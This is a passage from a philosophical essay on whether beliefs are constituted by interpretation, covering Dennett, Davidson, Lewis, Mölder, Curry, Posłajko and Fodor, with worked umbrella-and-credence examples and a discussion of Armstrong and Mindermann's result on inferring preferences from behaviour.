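Dennett knows that we use folk psychology for purposes other than prediction, such as sympathising with people and making sense of our own emotions. But he thinks these uses depend on prediction. A character in Proust may interest us because he is unpredictable, but only against a background of routine behaviour that we could have predicted.

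Dennett and Davidson both tell the interpreter to look for rationality, but for different reasons. Dennett recommends it because it works, and he thinks it works because evolution has designed us to believe and want roughly what we ought to. Davidson thinks a creature that was not largely rational would have no beliefs. As a result, they disagree about which creatures have beliefs. Davidson denies beliefs even to the monkeys that make alarm calls, whereas Dennett would say that a clam believes there is danger nearby, since we can use that belief to predict when it will open its shell.

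### Karl without an interpreter

Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974) shares its title with Davidson's essay but addresses a different problem. Lewis supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what he consists of, his physical history, and how he would have moved if things had been different. He asks how these facts determine what Karl believes and desires. Lewis sometimes imagines a "mighty knower" who works out the answer, but he says that this only dramatises the problem. The physical facts would determine what Karl believes even if nobody ever tried to find out.

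Lewis thinks the physical facts determine Karl's beliefs by way of our common-sense theory of persons, from which he draws six principles. Two matter most here. The *Rationalization Principle* requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. More exactly, his action should have the highest expected utility of those open to him, which is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely he thinks each is. The *Principle of Charity* requires him to have the beliefs and desires he ought to have by our standards, given the life he has led. These include any mistakes we would have made on his evidence, so despite its name, the principle is close to Grandy's principle of humanity.

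The remaining four principles concern language. One, for example, requires that Karl and the people he talks to share a convention of speaking the truth. Lewis prefers to apply these principles only after working out Karl's beliefs and desires. He first treats Karl's speech as just movement and noise, to be explained like the rest of his behaviour, and then asks what the words mean. He suspects that Davidson relies too much on language and too little on everything else people do.

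According to Lewis, our principles determine what Karl believes because they define what we are talking about when we talk about beliefs and desires. Something counts as a person's system of beliefs and desires only if it more or less fits the common-sense theory. It is then an empirical fact, though a very familiar one, that nearly every human has such a system.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, admits he was wrong to consider Karl in isolation. He compares people to pocket calculators of a single model. In that model, a certain hardware state amounts to having a particular number in register 17, because of what the state normally does. In a defective calculator, the state may do none of this, but a calculator in that state still has that number in register 17. In the same way, Karl might believe he is a fool because he is in a state that plays the role of that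 belief in most human beings, even if it doesn't play that role in him.

This change matters in the case of the creature whose stroke cut off one of its inner records from everything it says, does and infers. An interpreter who looked only at that creature would have no reason to ascribe the belief. On Lewis's revised theory, the creature may well have it, because the same kind of record guides other members of its species.

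Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, concludes that Lewis shouldn't be classed with Davidson. Lewis later called himself "a robust realist about beliefs and desires", meaning that they are inner states that cause what we do. He also compared the contents of beliefs to the numbers on a temperature scale. We use numbers to keep track of how temperatures are related, even though a temperature doesn't represent a number, and we similarly use propositions to keep track of what a person's inner states do.

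Elliott is right that, for Lewis, beliefs are not just patterns in behaviour, but the 1983 postscripts contain a version of the constitution claim. Lewis writes there that to desire fame is to be such that the best scheme of interpretation for your kind assigns you that desire. The inner state exists whatever the scheme is, but its place in the best scheme makes it a desire for fame.

### One umbrella, many beliefs

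Lewis needs more than the Rationalization Principle because people with very different beliefs can rationally do the same thing. Suppose an umbrella keeps you perfectly dry, and the trouble of carrying it counts as a loss of 1. Rosa's *credence* in rain, meaning how strongly she believes it will rain on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.5. Getting wet would be a loss of 10 for her, so her expected loss without the umbrella is 0.5 × 10 = 5. That is more than 1, so she takes it. Vera is nearly certain it will stay dry, with a credence in rain of only 0.02, but she is wearing a coat that rain would ruin, and getting wet would be a loss of 100. Her expected loss without the umbrella is 0.02 × 100 = 2, so she takes hers too.

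We could tell Rosa and Vera apart by making umbrellas more of a nuisance. If the nuisance rose to 3, Rosa would still carry one and Vera would not. But this test measures only a person's credence multiplied by her loss from getting wet. Tess has a credence of 0.05 and would lose 100 by getting wet, so her expected loss is 5, the same as Rosa's. She and Rosa will make the same choice however much of a nuisance umbrellas are.

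Following Ramsey, we might offer them a bet on rain with a prize worth 10 that has nothing to do with staying dry. Rosa would give at most 5 for the bet, and Tess at most 0.5. These amounts reveal their credences if the prize is worth the same to them in any weather, but it might not be. Una's credence in rain is 1/3, but she enjoys every prize twice as much on a wet day. She is indifferent between winning the prize if it rains and winning it if it stays dry, because 1/3 × 2 equals 2/3 × 1. Someone with a credence of 0.5 who enjoys prizes equally in all weathers would also be indifferent.

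Elliott points out that the theorems that recover a unique set of credences and values from an agent's preferences usually rely on unrealistic idealisations. Without these, the same preferences generally fit more than one set. He argues that Lewis never depended on such theorems, because Lewis also took account of Karl's evidence, including evidence that Karl never actually receives. For example, someone can be disposed to run from a red nose because they are afraid of clowns, even if they never meet one.

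Evidence does help in the umbrella case, because it can make Rosa and Tess start to behave differently. Suppose they hear a forecast of rain that each thinks is twice as likely when rain is coming as when it isn't. By the standard rule for updating credences, each should double her odds on rain. Rosa's odds go from 1:1 to 2:1, so her credence becomes 2/3 and she will now accept a cost of up to about 6.7 to have an umbrella. Tess's odds go from 1:19 to 2:19, so her credence is only about 0.095, but she has so much to lose that she will accept a cost of up to about 9.5.

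But we had to assume that they trusted the forecast equally. If Tess trusted it less, thinking it only about 1.36 times as likely when rain was coming as when it wasn't, she too would stop at 6.7. So we can't work out what she believes about the rain without knowing how much she trusts the forecaster.

### Which contents are eligible

Some differences in belief would never show up. Suppose Karl saves money to leave to his daughter. The obvious interpretation is that he wants her to have a good life after he dies and believes the money will help. Another is that he wants her life to go badly and believes the money will ruin her. Karl will not live to see the result, so we can't choose between the interpretations by whether it pleases or disappoints him. We also can't rely on his saying that he wants her to be happy, because Lewis interprets Karl's words only after settling what Karl believes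 and wants.

Elliott explains that in his later work Lewis used two sorts of principle to deal with this. *Principles of fit* require the contents we assign to Karl's states to match what those states do, including how they respond to evidence. Lewis accepted that many interpretations would fit equally well, so he added *principles of humanity*. These are presumptions about what people are apt to believe and want, and they serve mainly to choose between such interpretations.

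Some of these presumptions concern basic desires. In Lewis's example, it would be unintelligible for someone to crave a saucer of mud for its own sake. Others concern what people find plausible before they have any evidence. Karl has seen money do people good, so we should presume he expects it to do his daughter good too. Lewis also thought some contents are too contrived to be likely objects of belief or desire. We should not interpret Karl as wanting to live for an even number of weeks if he was born on a Monday and to have a long life otherwise. Commentators have written a lot about this last restriction, but Elliott considers it only one of several.

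Lewis admitted in 1974 that such presumptions merely express our own opinions about what is reasonable, but asked whether it would be better to go by an opinion we don't hold. That is a fair reply to someone who wants to know how to interpret Karl, but it is less helpful in explaining why our opinions should have any bearing on what Karl believes. To explain that, Lewis has to rely on his claim that the common-sense theory defines belief.

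J. R. G. Williams develops the theory differently in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2019). As Elliott describes it, Williams first settles what Karl's experiences represent and which options Karl is choosing between, without mentioning Karl's beliefs. He then uses charity and rationalization to find the beliefs and desires that best make sense of Karl's choices in light of those experiences. This approach is attractive because it avoids circularity. Charity applies to Karl's evidence and rationalization applies to his choices, so neither the evidence nor the choices should depend on the beliefs they are used to explain.

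Elliott thinks that Lewis can do without the first stage, because he can define experiences, options, beliefs and desires together, by the network of causes and effects that connects them. He uses Williams's example of an interpretation on which a person is always certain that the only thing she can do is what she in fact does. Whatever she does is then her best option, because it is her only one. Lewis can reject this interpretation because nobody with a normal life and reasonable expectations would come to believe such a thing. Williams cannot reject it on those grounds, because he has to decide what her options are before he considers her beliefs.

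### What simplicity leaves open

Rosa, Vera and Tess all choose rationally. If we allow for people who make mistakes, the problem becomes much worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider computer programs that try to work out what people want by observing what they do. They represent a person by two things. Her *reward function*, *R*, states how much she values each action in each situation. Her *planner*, *p*, turns a reward function into a *policy*, π, which states what she will do in each situation. All her good sense and all her biases belong to the planner. A planner and a reward function together are a possible interpretation of her if

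*p*(*R*) = π.

Suppose that the observer already knows Rosa's policy perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that she could still have any reward function, because for each one there is a planner that would produce her policy. They also prove that choosing the simplest interpretation does not solve this problem, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the interpretation.

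Suppose Rosa carries an umbrella when the sky is grey and leaves it at home when the sky is clear. All the interpretations in this table fit her policy.

| What Rosa wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To stay dry without needless trouble | Fairly sensibly, with some human failings |
| Nothing | She does the same things whatever she wants |
| To carry an umbrella under grey skies and leave it behind under clear ones | She always does what she most wants |
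| Not to do either of those things | She always does what she least wants |
| To get wet, and to go to needless trouble | Like the sensible Rosa, but aiming at the opposite of what she wants |

The three interpretations in the middle rows are trivial, but they are also very simple. Any interpretation that fits Rosa must contain enough information to work out her policy, and once a program has the policy it needs only a few more lines to construct one of the trivial interpretations. None of them can therefore be much longer than the shortest interpretation that fits. The interpretation in the last row is about as simple as the ordinary one in the first, because it merely reverses both her desires and her way of choosing. (The proofs assume a programming language in which these extra steps are short. One could design a language in which the ordinary interpretation was the shortest of all.)

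Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the ordinary interpretation is more complex than the trivial ones, because it has to specify exactly how strong each of Rosa's biases is. They present this as a conjecture because nobody has precisely defined a reasonable interpretation.

Their results concern preferences, and their model does not represent beliefs separately. They mention false beliefs only as one of the human limitations that make behaviour less than ideal. But we can easily construct a similar argument about belief. Perhaps Rosa thinks that grey skies mean dry weather, and always acts as if the opposite of what she believes were true. This interpretation fits her behaviour as well as the ordinary one and is hardly more complicated.

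There could still be a fact about what Rosa believes. The observer in the theorem knows only what Rosa does, and a representationalist will say that the fact lies in her head. An interpreter who brings in further assumptions may also be discovering what Rosa believes rather than deciding it. A geologist has to assume something about past rates of radioactive decay to date a rock, but the rock's age does not depend on what she assumes.

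Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and their judgements often agree. They argue that people therefore share some assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that people did not learn these assumptions from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would be sufficient.

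Dennett might say of the trivial interpretations, as he does of the lectern, that they give us no predictions we didn't already have. But if the ordinary interpretation of Rosa gives us a brief and fairly accurate set of predictions, we can construct a new trivial interpretation on which she wants nothing and simply does whatever the ordinary one predicts. The two make the same predictions, and the trivial one takes hardly any longer to state. The ordinary one is better because it follows Dennett's procedure, which starts from what Rosa ought to believe and want. The words "most predictive" leave out this part of his theory, which he needs.

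Lewis has a more direct reply, because he never supposed that simplicity was enough. An interpretation on which someone wants nothing, or always does what she least wants, does not come close to fitting the common-sense theory of persons, so it does not describe beliefs and desires at all. Lewis went further and said that if anyone proved that two different interpretations could satisfy all our principles perfectly, this would show only that we had not yet found all the principles. He was right to call this a credo, since no example could count against it.

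Lewis is more relaxed about interpretations that satisfy the principles imperfectly. Several compromises may be equally good, as perhaps they are for the confused desires of a compulsive thief. Where the best interpretations conflict, Lewis accepts that Karl's attitudes are indeterminate. Neither Jones nor Brown has a perfect interpretation of Ella, so Lewis could agree with Dennett that there may be no fact about which of them is right.

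Lewis's reply depends on our sharing a common-sense theory, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that we may not entirely share one. In a 1984 study, Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Dennett had already allowed that two cultures might ascribe quite different beliefs to the same person, but he thought there would still be an objective fact about how well each set of ascriptions predicted what that person did. The difficulty is greater for Lewis, because if the theory that defines belief varies between cultures, he has to say whose theory determines what Karl believes.

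## Mölder and Curry: belief as fixed by actual practices of ascription

Bruno Mölder would say that a community's understanding of belief determines what Karl believes. Devin Curry would say that every ascriber's understanding does, but only relative to that ascriber. Neither view requires an interpreter with superhuman powers.

### Ascriptions that would stand

Mölder set out his view, the *ascription theory*, in *Mind Ascribed* (2010). Its central claim is a biconditional:

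*S* believes that *p* if and only if the belief that *p* is canonically ascribable to *S*.

An ascription is canonical only if it makes coherent sense of the information about the person and needs no revision. Curry explains the second condition as meaning that competent members of the community would have no "warranted objections" to the ascription.

Suppose Sydney's flatmate sees her walk to the fridge and says she thinks there is beer in it. He doesn't know that she drank the last bottle an hour ago and is fetching milk. His guess is reasonable, but anyone who knew about the bottle could object to it, so it is not canonical. If he then learns about the bottle and the milk, he can make an ascription that nobody competent would fault, even without knowing everything about Sydney.

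The biconditional concerns what it takes to have a belief, and Mölder denies that it gives the meaning of the word "belief". In *Mind Re-ascribed* he compares having a belief to owning a house. What makes something a house is different from what makes it yours, which involves a good deal of law. Similarly, people can know what "belief" means without ever having thought about ascribability.

Mölder gives three reasons against letting an ideal interpreter set the standard for what we believe. First, we can't consider all the evidence or work out which reading of it is the most coherent, so we could match her ascriptions only by luck. He thinks that ascribing beliefs would lose its point if ordinary people could not in principle do it correctly. Second, no such interpreter exists, here or in any world much like ours, so nobody will ever have to revise an ascription because she disagrees with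 it. He takes the third reason from his critic Henry Jackman. Nobody can write down complete rules for deciding which interpretation fits a body of evidence best, so there may be no single answer that even an ideal interpreter would reach, and in that case her answer could not fix what we believe.

The first reason is weaker than it looks. Once the flatmate knows about the empty bottle, he and the ideal interpreter will agree that Sydney doesn't expect to find beer, and their agreement is hardly luck, since both rely on the same evidence. The flatmate can't be certain that no further evidence would change the verdict, but that is true of almost any judgement. Jackman's point is more serious. Mölder can accommodate it because he allows a range of acceptable ascriptions, but two ascriptions in that range might conflict. He holds that a conflict is a good reason to look for further revisions,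 but the search might fail.

### Is a canonical belief a fiction?

Slors (2015), in *Interpretivism and the Meaning of Mental State Ascriptions*, worries that Mölder's account leaves room for the objection that interpretationists don't believe in beliefs. If most people take themselves to be talking about inner states that cause behaviour, and there are no such states, then we only treat one another *as if* we had beliefs, because it is useful. Slors, himself an interpretationist, proposes in reply that an ascription means no more than our practice of ascribing puts into it, which is a set of claims about what someone would do. Ascriptions would then not be about inner causes, so we would not be pretending even if there were none. To say that John believes Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands is to say, among other things, that he will point to Amsterdam when someone asks him to find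 the capital on a map.

Mölder thinks this remedy makes meanings unstable. What John would do depends on everything else in his mind, so "John believes that it is raining" would change its meaning whenever John changed. He also thinks the remedy is unnecessary. Pretending means knowingly treating things as other than they are, whereas people who ascribe beliefs are trying to say something true. Canonicality gives a standard for their ascriptions, and when an ascription meets it, the person described really has the belief.

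She has it, however, only in an undemanding sense. Mölder calls beliefs *pleonastic*, meaning that to have one is simply for a certain description to be true of you. He thinks belief is like dust in one respect, a comparison he quotes from Dennett. Scientists discovered what water is, but they could not discover that the stuff behind the bookcase was never dust, because there is nothing more to dust than our everyday concept of it.

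Mölder tests the theory on an imaginary community whose members explain everything people do by states of the soul. Under our own folk psychology, "Her soul hurts" is never canonical, and the best we can say is that she believes her soul hurts, but under theirs it may well be canonical. Mölder accepts that what mental states someone has is relative to a folk psychology. To avoid total relativism, he says we should prefer whichever folk psychology allows more canonical ascriptions. This is a poor way to choose, at least if we simply count ascriptions, because the soul community could double its total by deciding that every belief comes with a matching stir of the soul, which people detect by the same evidence as the belief.

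### The priest and the deacon

Curry's main case concerns a Roman Catholic parishioner who has been asking awkward questions about the resurrection and has told her Bible study group that she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing." She also goes to mass every Sunday, professes her faith in the Apostles' Creed, and never misses a parish barbecue. The deacon thinks that the faithful accept what their pastors teach them, and concludes that she does not believe Jesus rose from the dead. The priest thinks that believers can have any number of difficulties and that taking a thoughtful part in the life of the church is the surest sign of faith, so he concludes that she does believe it.

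The two men agree about everything else. They know what she does, what she intends, what passes through her mind, and how she feels. Their disagreement still matters to them because the deacon wants to bring her to a belief he thinks she lacks, while the priest wants to strengthen one he thinks she has.

Curry's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. To believe something is to be aptly interpretable as believing it.
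2. An interpretation is apt if the person's dispositions to act, react, think and feel are a good enough match for the ascriber's model of someone with that belief.
3. No norm picks out one model as the model that every ascriber's verdict must answer to.
4. The parishioner's dispositions match the priest's model of belief in the resurrection, and they do not match the deacon's.
5. So she believes in the resurrection relative to the priest's model and lacks that belief relative to the deacon's, and neither man is mistaken.

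Curry's first step is to assume interpretationism. He adapts the second from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who holds that to believe something is to match the stereotype of a person who believes it. The third step is the controversial one, because Davidson, Dennett and Mölder each rely on a standard that all ascribers share: respectively, making people intelligible, predicting them, and conforming to the community.

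Against all three, Curry points out that we ascribe beliefs for many purposes, such as judging people, keeping them in line and managing what others think of them, and that a model suited to one purpose may not suit another. He also argues that even if one model is better, people who use a worse one may still be saying something true. For example, a black bear might see ripe raspberries as a brighter red than we do, and so find them more easily among the leaves, but we would not be wrong about the colour raspberries have for us.

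Someone could reply that a norm does help to fix belief. Curry thinks this would only bring the relativity back in another form, since different purposes would call for different norms. If the deacon wanted to predict the parishioner's next awkward question and the priest wanted to unite his parish, each might have the right model for his purpose.

He accepts some odd consequences. Suppose the deacon adopts the priest's model. The parishioner now believes in the resurrection relative to the deacon, though nothing about her has changed. The deacon was also right earlier, when he said she didn't believe in it. She can't settle the matter by saying what she believes, either. She may know things about her own thoughts that the two men don't, but she too is applying a model, and what she believes relative to it is a third fact alongside the other two.

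Ascribers can still be wrong. Nadia was wrong about George, the secret meat-eater, by the standard of her own model, and the deacon could be wrong in the same way. Suppose that his model of a believer gives great weight to private prayer and that, unknown to him, the parishioner sincerely thanks the risen Christ every night. If this is enough for her to match his model, then she believes in the resurrection relative to the deacon, even if he says she doesn't. On Curry's view, however, he cannot be wrong if he gets the facts about her right and compares them correctly with his model.

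### Whose standard?

Mölder would say that at least one of the two men has failed to meet the community's standard. Curry asks whether that community is the congregation, the diocese, Western culture or everyone who has a folk psychology. If most of the parish agrees with the priest but most of the diocese agrees with the deacon, Mölder has to choose between the two communities or say that the parishioner's belief is relative to a community. He says that the situation determines which information and which revisions are relevant, but the situation here includes both the parish and the diocese. Since he already allows that mental states are relative to a folk psychology, it is hard to see what reason he could give against relativising them further.

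Curry also objects that a community's model is only an abstraction from the models in its members' heads, which are what people actually use to ascribe beliefs. This objection is less persuasive. The meaning of "uncle" in English is presumably also an abstraction from how many people use the word, but a man who counts his father's cousins as uncles is wrong about how many uncles he has, rather than right relative to himself. Mölder likewise claims that mental terms have a shared meaning that individual eccentricities don't change.

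(Curry also takes Mölder to hold that members of a community *ought* to ascribe beliefs as the community does. Mölder denies it. On his account, canonicality merely sorts ascriptions into those that fix what someone believes and those that don't, and a person who makes one of the latter has broken no rule that binds her. If so, Curry's warnings about mixing norms with metaphysics miss him, and they disagree only about whose standard does the sorting.)

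Curry also faces a version of the "uncle" problem. He imagines that the priest counted people as believing in the resurrection only if they supported the Alabama Crimson Tide and kept a straight face when his toupee slipped. Curry then has to explain why that would be a model of *belief*. He answers that beliefs exist only relative to models of taking the world to be a certain way, and that social pressure keeps people's models from straying far from this. But then every model has to meet the same standard, and the deacon can appeal to it to argue that going to barbecues shows that the parishioner belongs to the church but shows very little about whether she takes a man to have come back from the dead.

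It is also unclear what the two men are arguing about. If the priest is right relative to his model and the deacon is right relative to his, they don't contradict each other, just as two people don't when one says "I'm hungry" and the other says "I'm not". Curry replies that they still have to settle a practical question, which is what model they ought to use in deciding how to counsel her. He adds that each could come to see that the other is right relative to the other's model, and that they would understand her better as a result. These matters are worth discussing, but the two men thought they were discussing whether she believes.

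We can also explain without relativism why neither man seems to be making a mistake. Schwitzgebel describes some people as "in-between" believing and not believing, because they match the stereotype in some respects and not in others. If the parishioner is one of them, both men are wrong to insist on a yes or no answer. Curry himself says that if they set aside their general models and described her in detail, they might well agree that her attitude is sceptical but reverent. The case shows that relativism about belief is coherent, but by itself it gives little reason to prefer relativism to this simpler explanation.

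### Shaping minds

A father who tells his small son "You know it's wrong to hit people" may be describing the boy, but he is also telling him what sort of person to be. The philosopher Victoria McGeer has written about how folk psychology regulates people in this way. Tad Zawidzki uses the word *mindshaping* for a wider group of practices that make people think and behave more alike, including imitation, teaching, enforcing norms and telling stories about oneself. According to Curry, mindshaping also makes people's *models* of belief more alike, which is why cases like the parishioner's are unusual. Mölder thinks mindshaping helps to explain why folk psychology is so successful, since people who grow up with folk psychology become people who can be understood in its terms.

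None of this yet supports the constitution claim. Suppose the priest treats the parishioner as a believer for a year and asks her to read the lesson at Easter, and her doubts fade. Treating her as a believer has helped to make her one, but by changing how she thinks and feels, so a philosopher who holds that beliefs are representations in the brain can accept the whole story. Curry's account of the deacon is closer to the constitution claim. On that account, the deacon could revise his model while the parishioner was asleep, and this would change what she believes relative to him without having any effect on her.

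Curry holds that a community's standards may cause its members to adopt certain models, by teaching, teasing or coercion, but that only the models people actually have fix what anyone believes. Evidence that mindshaping is widespread therefore does much to explain how people come to be alike, but it has no bearing on whether an ascriber's model is part of what it is to have a belief.

### Posłajko's boulders

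Krzysztof Posłajko accepts much of what Mölder says but thinks that interpretation is an unnecessary addition. In *Unreal Beliefs* (2024) he defends *minimal non-realism*, the view that people have beliefs, and ascriptions of them are often true, but beliefs are not real. By "real" he means roughly what Lewis meant by "natural". Real properties make the things that have them objectively similar, figure in causal explanations, and bear some explanatory relation to more basic properties. Posłajko argues that beliefs do none of this. He also holds that ordinary people mistakenly think of beliefs as inner causes of behaviour, and that we should revise the concept to remove the mistake.

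In *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, Posłajko compares believers to heads of state. Heads of state exist, and we have good reasons for singling them out, but they have little of interest in common, since some are near-dictators and others have ceremonial roles. Predators, by contrast, share a good deal besides hunting other animals, so if we learn that something is a predator, we can predict much else about it.

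Curry, in *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, replies that Posłajko is looking for the similarities in the wrong place. Suppose Alicja says, truly, that Jan and Lena think Poland will qualify for the World Cup. Jan and Lena are similar in that both fit Alicja's model, and knowing this helps her predict how they will bet and how disappointed they will be. Zawidzki similarly argues that believing something is a specific social role, which a community maintains much as it maintains the role of mother.

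Posłajko answers that any such role would be too thin to predict much. He borrows an example from Crispin Wright. Someone who believes the sea is cold may refuse to go in, or may plunge in happily because he likes cold water or wants to show how tough he is. Once we allow for odd tastes and weak wills, we can't rely on him to do much apart from saying that the sea is cold. Posłajko is right about beliefs taken one at a time, but Alicja also knows that Jan and Lena like a bet and want Poland to win, and she can predict what they will do from the combination.

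His challenge to Mölder is about constitution. Geologists call a rock a boulder if it is more than 25.6 centimetres across. Boulders are not a natural kind, and being a boulder is a clear example of a pleonastic property, but nobody thinks that interpretation makes a rock a boulder. He asks why interpretation should then make someone a believer.

Mölder replied in the journal *Studia Semiotyczne* in 2025. He distinguishes fixing the conditions for applying a word from meeting them. Convention fixes how big a rock must be to count as a boulder, and we can then check a rock's size with a tape measure. But even after we fix what "believes" means, we have to put together different information in each case and find the most coherent way of interpreting it. There is no rule for doing this, so Mölder concludes that we can't leave the interpreter out. He adds that nobody actually has to interpret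 the person, since a belief is a lightweight fact and needs only a lightweight constitution.

Posłajko, in the same issue, asks whether this difference between boulders and beliefs lies in how we find out about them or in what they are. If the difference is only that beliefs are harder to ascribe, nearly everyone can accept it, and it does seem to be only that. People who sort day-old chicks by sex for a living often can't say how they do it, and no rule they could write down would replace their skill, but their sorting doesn't determine what sex the chicks are.

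Mölder does better when he asks what belief ascriptions would be for after Posłajko's revision. If Sydney's belief that there is beer in the fridge plays no part in causing her to go there, why mention it? Posłajko suggests that we would still ascribe beliefs to show what reasons justify people's actions, as we already do, but would stop treating them as causes. This keeps the link between belief and making sense of people, but it gives up a lot. Someone who asks why Sydney went to the fridge usually wants to know what caused her to go, and would not be satisfied with a good reason that played no part in her going.

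Curry (2023), in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, gives Posłajko a different answer. If believing something is having certain dispositions, something has to determine which dispositions make up which belief. They could go together because a single inner state produces them, but then the belief might as well be that state. Curry thinks the only other good answer is that they go together in somebody's model. He compares beliefs to nutrients. A peach would contain the same chemicals if nothing ate peaches, but there would be no reason to call some of them nutrients. In the same way, he says, people in a world without interpreters would have all their dispositions but no beliefs.

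But this argument also applies to boulders. Nothing in nature groups together the rocks that are more than 25.6 centimetres across, and we would have no reason to single them out if we weren't interested in sizes, but boulders existed long before geologists did. Curry would prefer to compare beliefs with money, which does depend on how people treat it. However, people can no longer buy things with a banknote once everyone stops treating it as money, whereas Sydney would still go to the fridge when she wanted a beer even if everyone stopped ascribing beliefs.

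## The opposing view: beliefs come before ascriptions

Belief-first philosophers can easily explain why Sydney would go on fetching beer even if nobody ascribed beliefs. She would still believe there was some in the fridge. When her flatmate says she believes this, they think he is reporting a state she was already in.

Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) gave this view its best-known form. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* describes him as a leading critic of behaviourism in the 1960s, along with Hilary Putnam and Noam Chomsky. Dennett (1988) reviewed Fodor's later book *Psychosemantics* and summed up its Intentional Realism as the view that beliefs and desires are "real, causally involved, determinately contentful states". Dennett counted himself and Davidson among the many philosophers who expected science to accommodate folk psychology only indirectly.

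### Sentences in the head

Fodor was a representationalist. His theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* presents it, comes to this:

*X* believes that *p* if and only if *X* believes* some mental representation that means that *p*.

A mental representation is an inner item that has a meaning. Fodor thought that these items were like sentences, in a mental language that philosophers often call Mentalese. The formula does not mention an interpreter. Its asterisk marks a relation between a person and one of her inner sentences. Sydney believes* a sentence if it plays the role typical of a belief in her, for example by serving as a premise when she reasons and combining with her desires to produce action. Philosophers say that such a sentence is in her "belief box", which stands for this role and need not be a place in the brain. If the same sentence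 played the role typical of a desire, she would want there to be beer in the fridge.

The formula can't cover everything we ordinarily count as belief. You believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter, but you probably had no inner sentence to that effect until now. Fodor therefore restricted his theory to *core cases*, in which a belief affects a person's thinking. Eric Schwitzgebel notes that someone who believes that there are eight planets seems also to believe that there are fewer than nine, and asks whether she believes that there are fewer than 127. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, who defend representationalism, reply that psychologists could test which of these beliefs she has stored. If she has stored the first and has to infer the others, she should, other things being equal, take longer to agree with the others.

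Fodor left it to psychology to discover exactly what a belief does. Other functionalists, such as Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, take the role of belief from our everyday practice of explaining and predicting people, and allow any inner machinery to fill it. They still put beliefs before ascriptions, because in their view everyday practice settles which states we call beliefs, but people would be in those states even without the practice.

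### What makes Sydney get up

One argument for the belief-first view is that beliefs make things happen. In a simple form, it runs as follows.

1. Sydney's belief that there is beer in the fridge helps to cause her walk to the kitchen.
2. The fact that an observer would credit her with this belief does not help to cause her walk.
3. So having the belief is not the same thing as being such that an observer would credit her with it.

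Curry would reject the first step. According to *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs*, he follows Gilbert Ryle in holding that when we explain what people do by their beliefs, we give their reasons and show how the action fits their general tendencies, without citing causes. But people can have a reason for doing something and do it for a different one. Suppose Sydney has two good reasons to go to the kitchen, because she wants a beer and also wants to let the cat out by the kitchen door. If she goes only because of the cat, listing her reasons doesn't show which one she acted on, since the beer is on the list too. Davidson used this kind of point in 1963 to argue that reasons are causes.

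Lewis could accept all three steps. He thought that a belief is an inner state that causes what we do, and that its place in the best scheme of interpretation makes it the belief it is. The argument counts against his view only if it shows that the state causes Sydney's walk *because* it is a belief about beer. When an expensive brick breaks a window, its price plays no part in the breaking. If a state is about beer only because of its place in a scheme, then its being about beer seems to play no part in causing the walk either.

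But Fodor has a similar problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that, on his theory, the brain is a computer and mental processes depend on the syntax of inner sentences. A computer responds to the form of its symbols, whatever they mean, so it is unclear why it should matter that Sydney's sentence is about beer. Fodor answered that the laws of psychology concern what people believe and want, while the mechanisms that sustain those laws are computational. This is reasonable, but Dennett can say much the same about the patterns that the intentional stance picks out. The causal argument is therefore strong against anyone who thinks a belief is only an observer's readiness to ascribe it, but much weaker against Lewis.

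### John loves Mary

Fodor also argued from the range of thoughts that people can have. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John. According to *Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought*, he held that the best explanation is that having either thought means being related to something complex, whose parts are JOHN, MARY and X LOVES Y. Someone who has the parts can combine them in either order. If the two thoughts had no parts in common, a person might be able to have one and not the other, like a tourist who has memorized a few foreign sentences.

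Many philosophers agree that the proposition that it is cold and wet is made up of simpler propositions. Fodor adds that a person's state of believing it also has parts, one of which is present when she believes only that it is cold.

An interpretationist might reply that we would hesitate to say that someone was thinking that John loves Mary if they could not understand the idea that Mary loves John. The link between being able to think one thought and being able to think the other would then follow partly from our standards for ascribing thoughts. But we would still want to know how people meet those standards, and inner structure would explain that.

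The structure need not be entirely like that of a language. Some philosophers think we believe things by means of mental maps. Like the words in a sentence, the parts of a map can be rearranged, to show the pub north of the church or the church north of the pub. Maps are less suited to expressing logical relations, since no ordinary map shows only that the pub is *not* north of the church, or only that it is north of either the church or the school. Many cognitive scientists therefore allow for several kinds of representation. Inner maps would suit the belief-first view as well as inner sentences do, because neither depends on an observer.

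### Sorting cards and telling lies

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum draw on a psychology study from the 1950s in which people were quicker and more accurate at making a pile of spades and clubs than at making a pile of cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, even though the two piles contain the same cards. A representationalist can explain the difference by the form of the instructions people had in mind. Someone who has picked up a spade and is looking for "non-diamonds and non-hearts" must take an extra step. A dispositionalist could say that the two beliefs are different dispositions, one to sort quickly and the other to sort slowly, but that would only restate the result.

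In another experiment, people read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". Researchers then showed them a 3 too briefly for them to notice consciously, which made it easier for them to respond to an 8. Showing them an 8 did not make it easier to respond to a 3. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that the mind draws some inferences automatically, guided by the form of its representations.

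They also cite a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith. Volunteers spent a long time turning knobs, and the experimenters then asked them to tell the next participants that it had been fun. Some were paid $20 for this lie and others $1. Those paid $1 later said they had enjoyed the task more than those paid $20 did. On the usual explanation, they thought of themselves as decent people and had no good excuse for lying, so they relieved their discomfort by coming to believe what they had said. Later experiments of this kind have had mixed results. If this explanation is right, beliefs affect one another in ways we would not predict by asking what it would be rational to believe.

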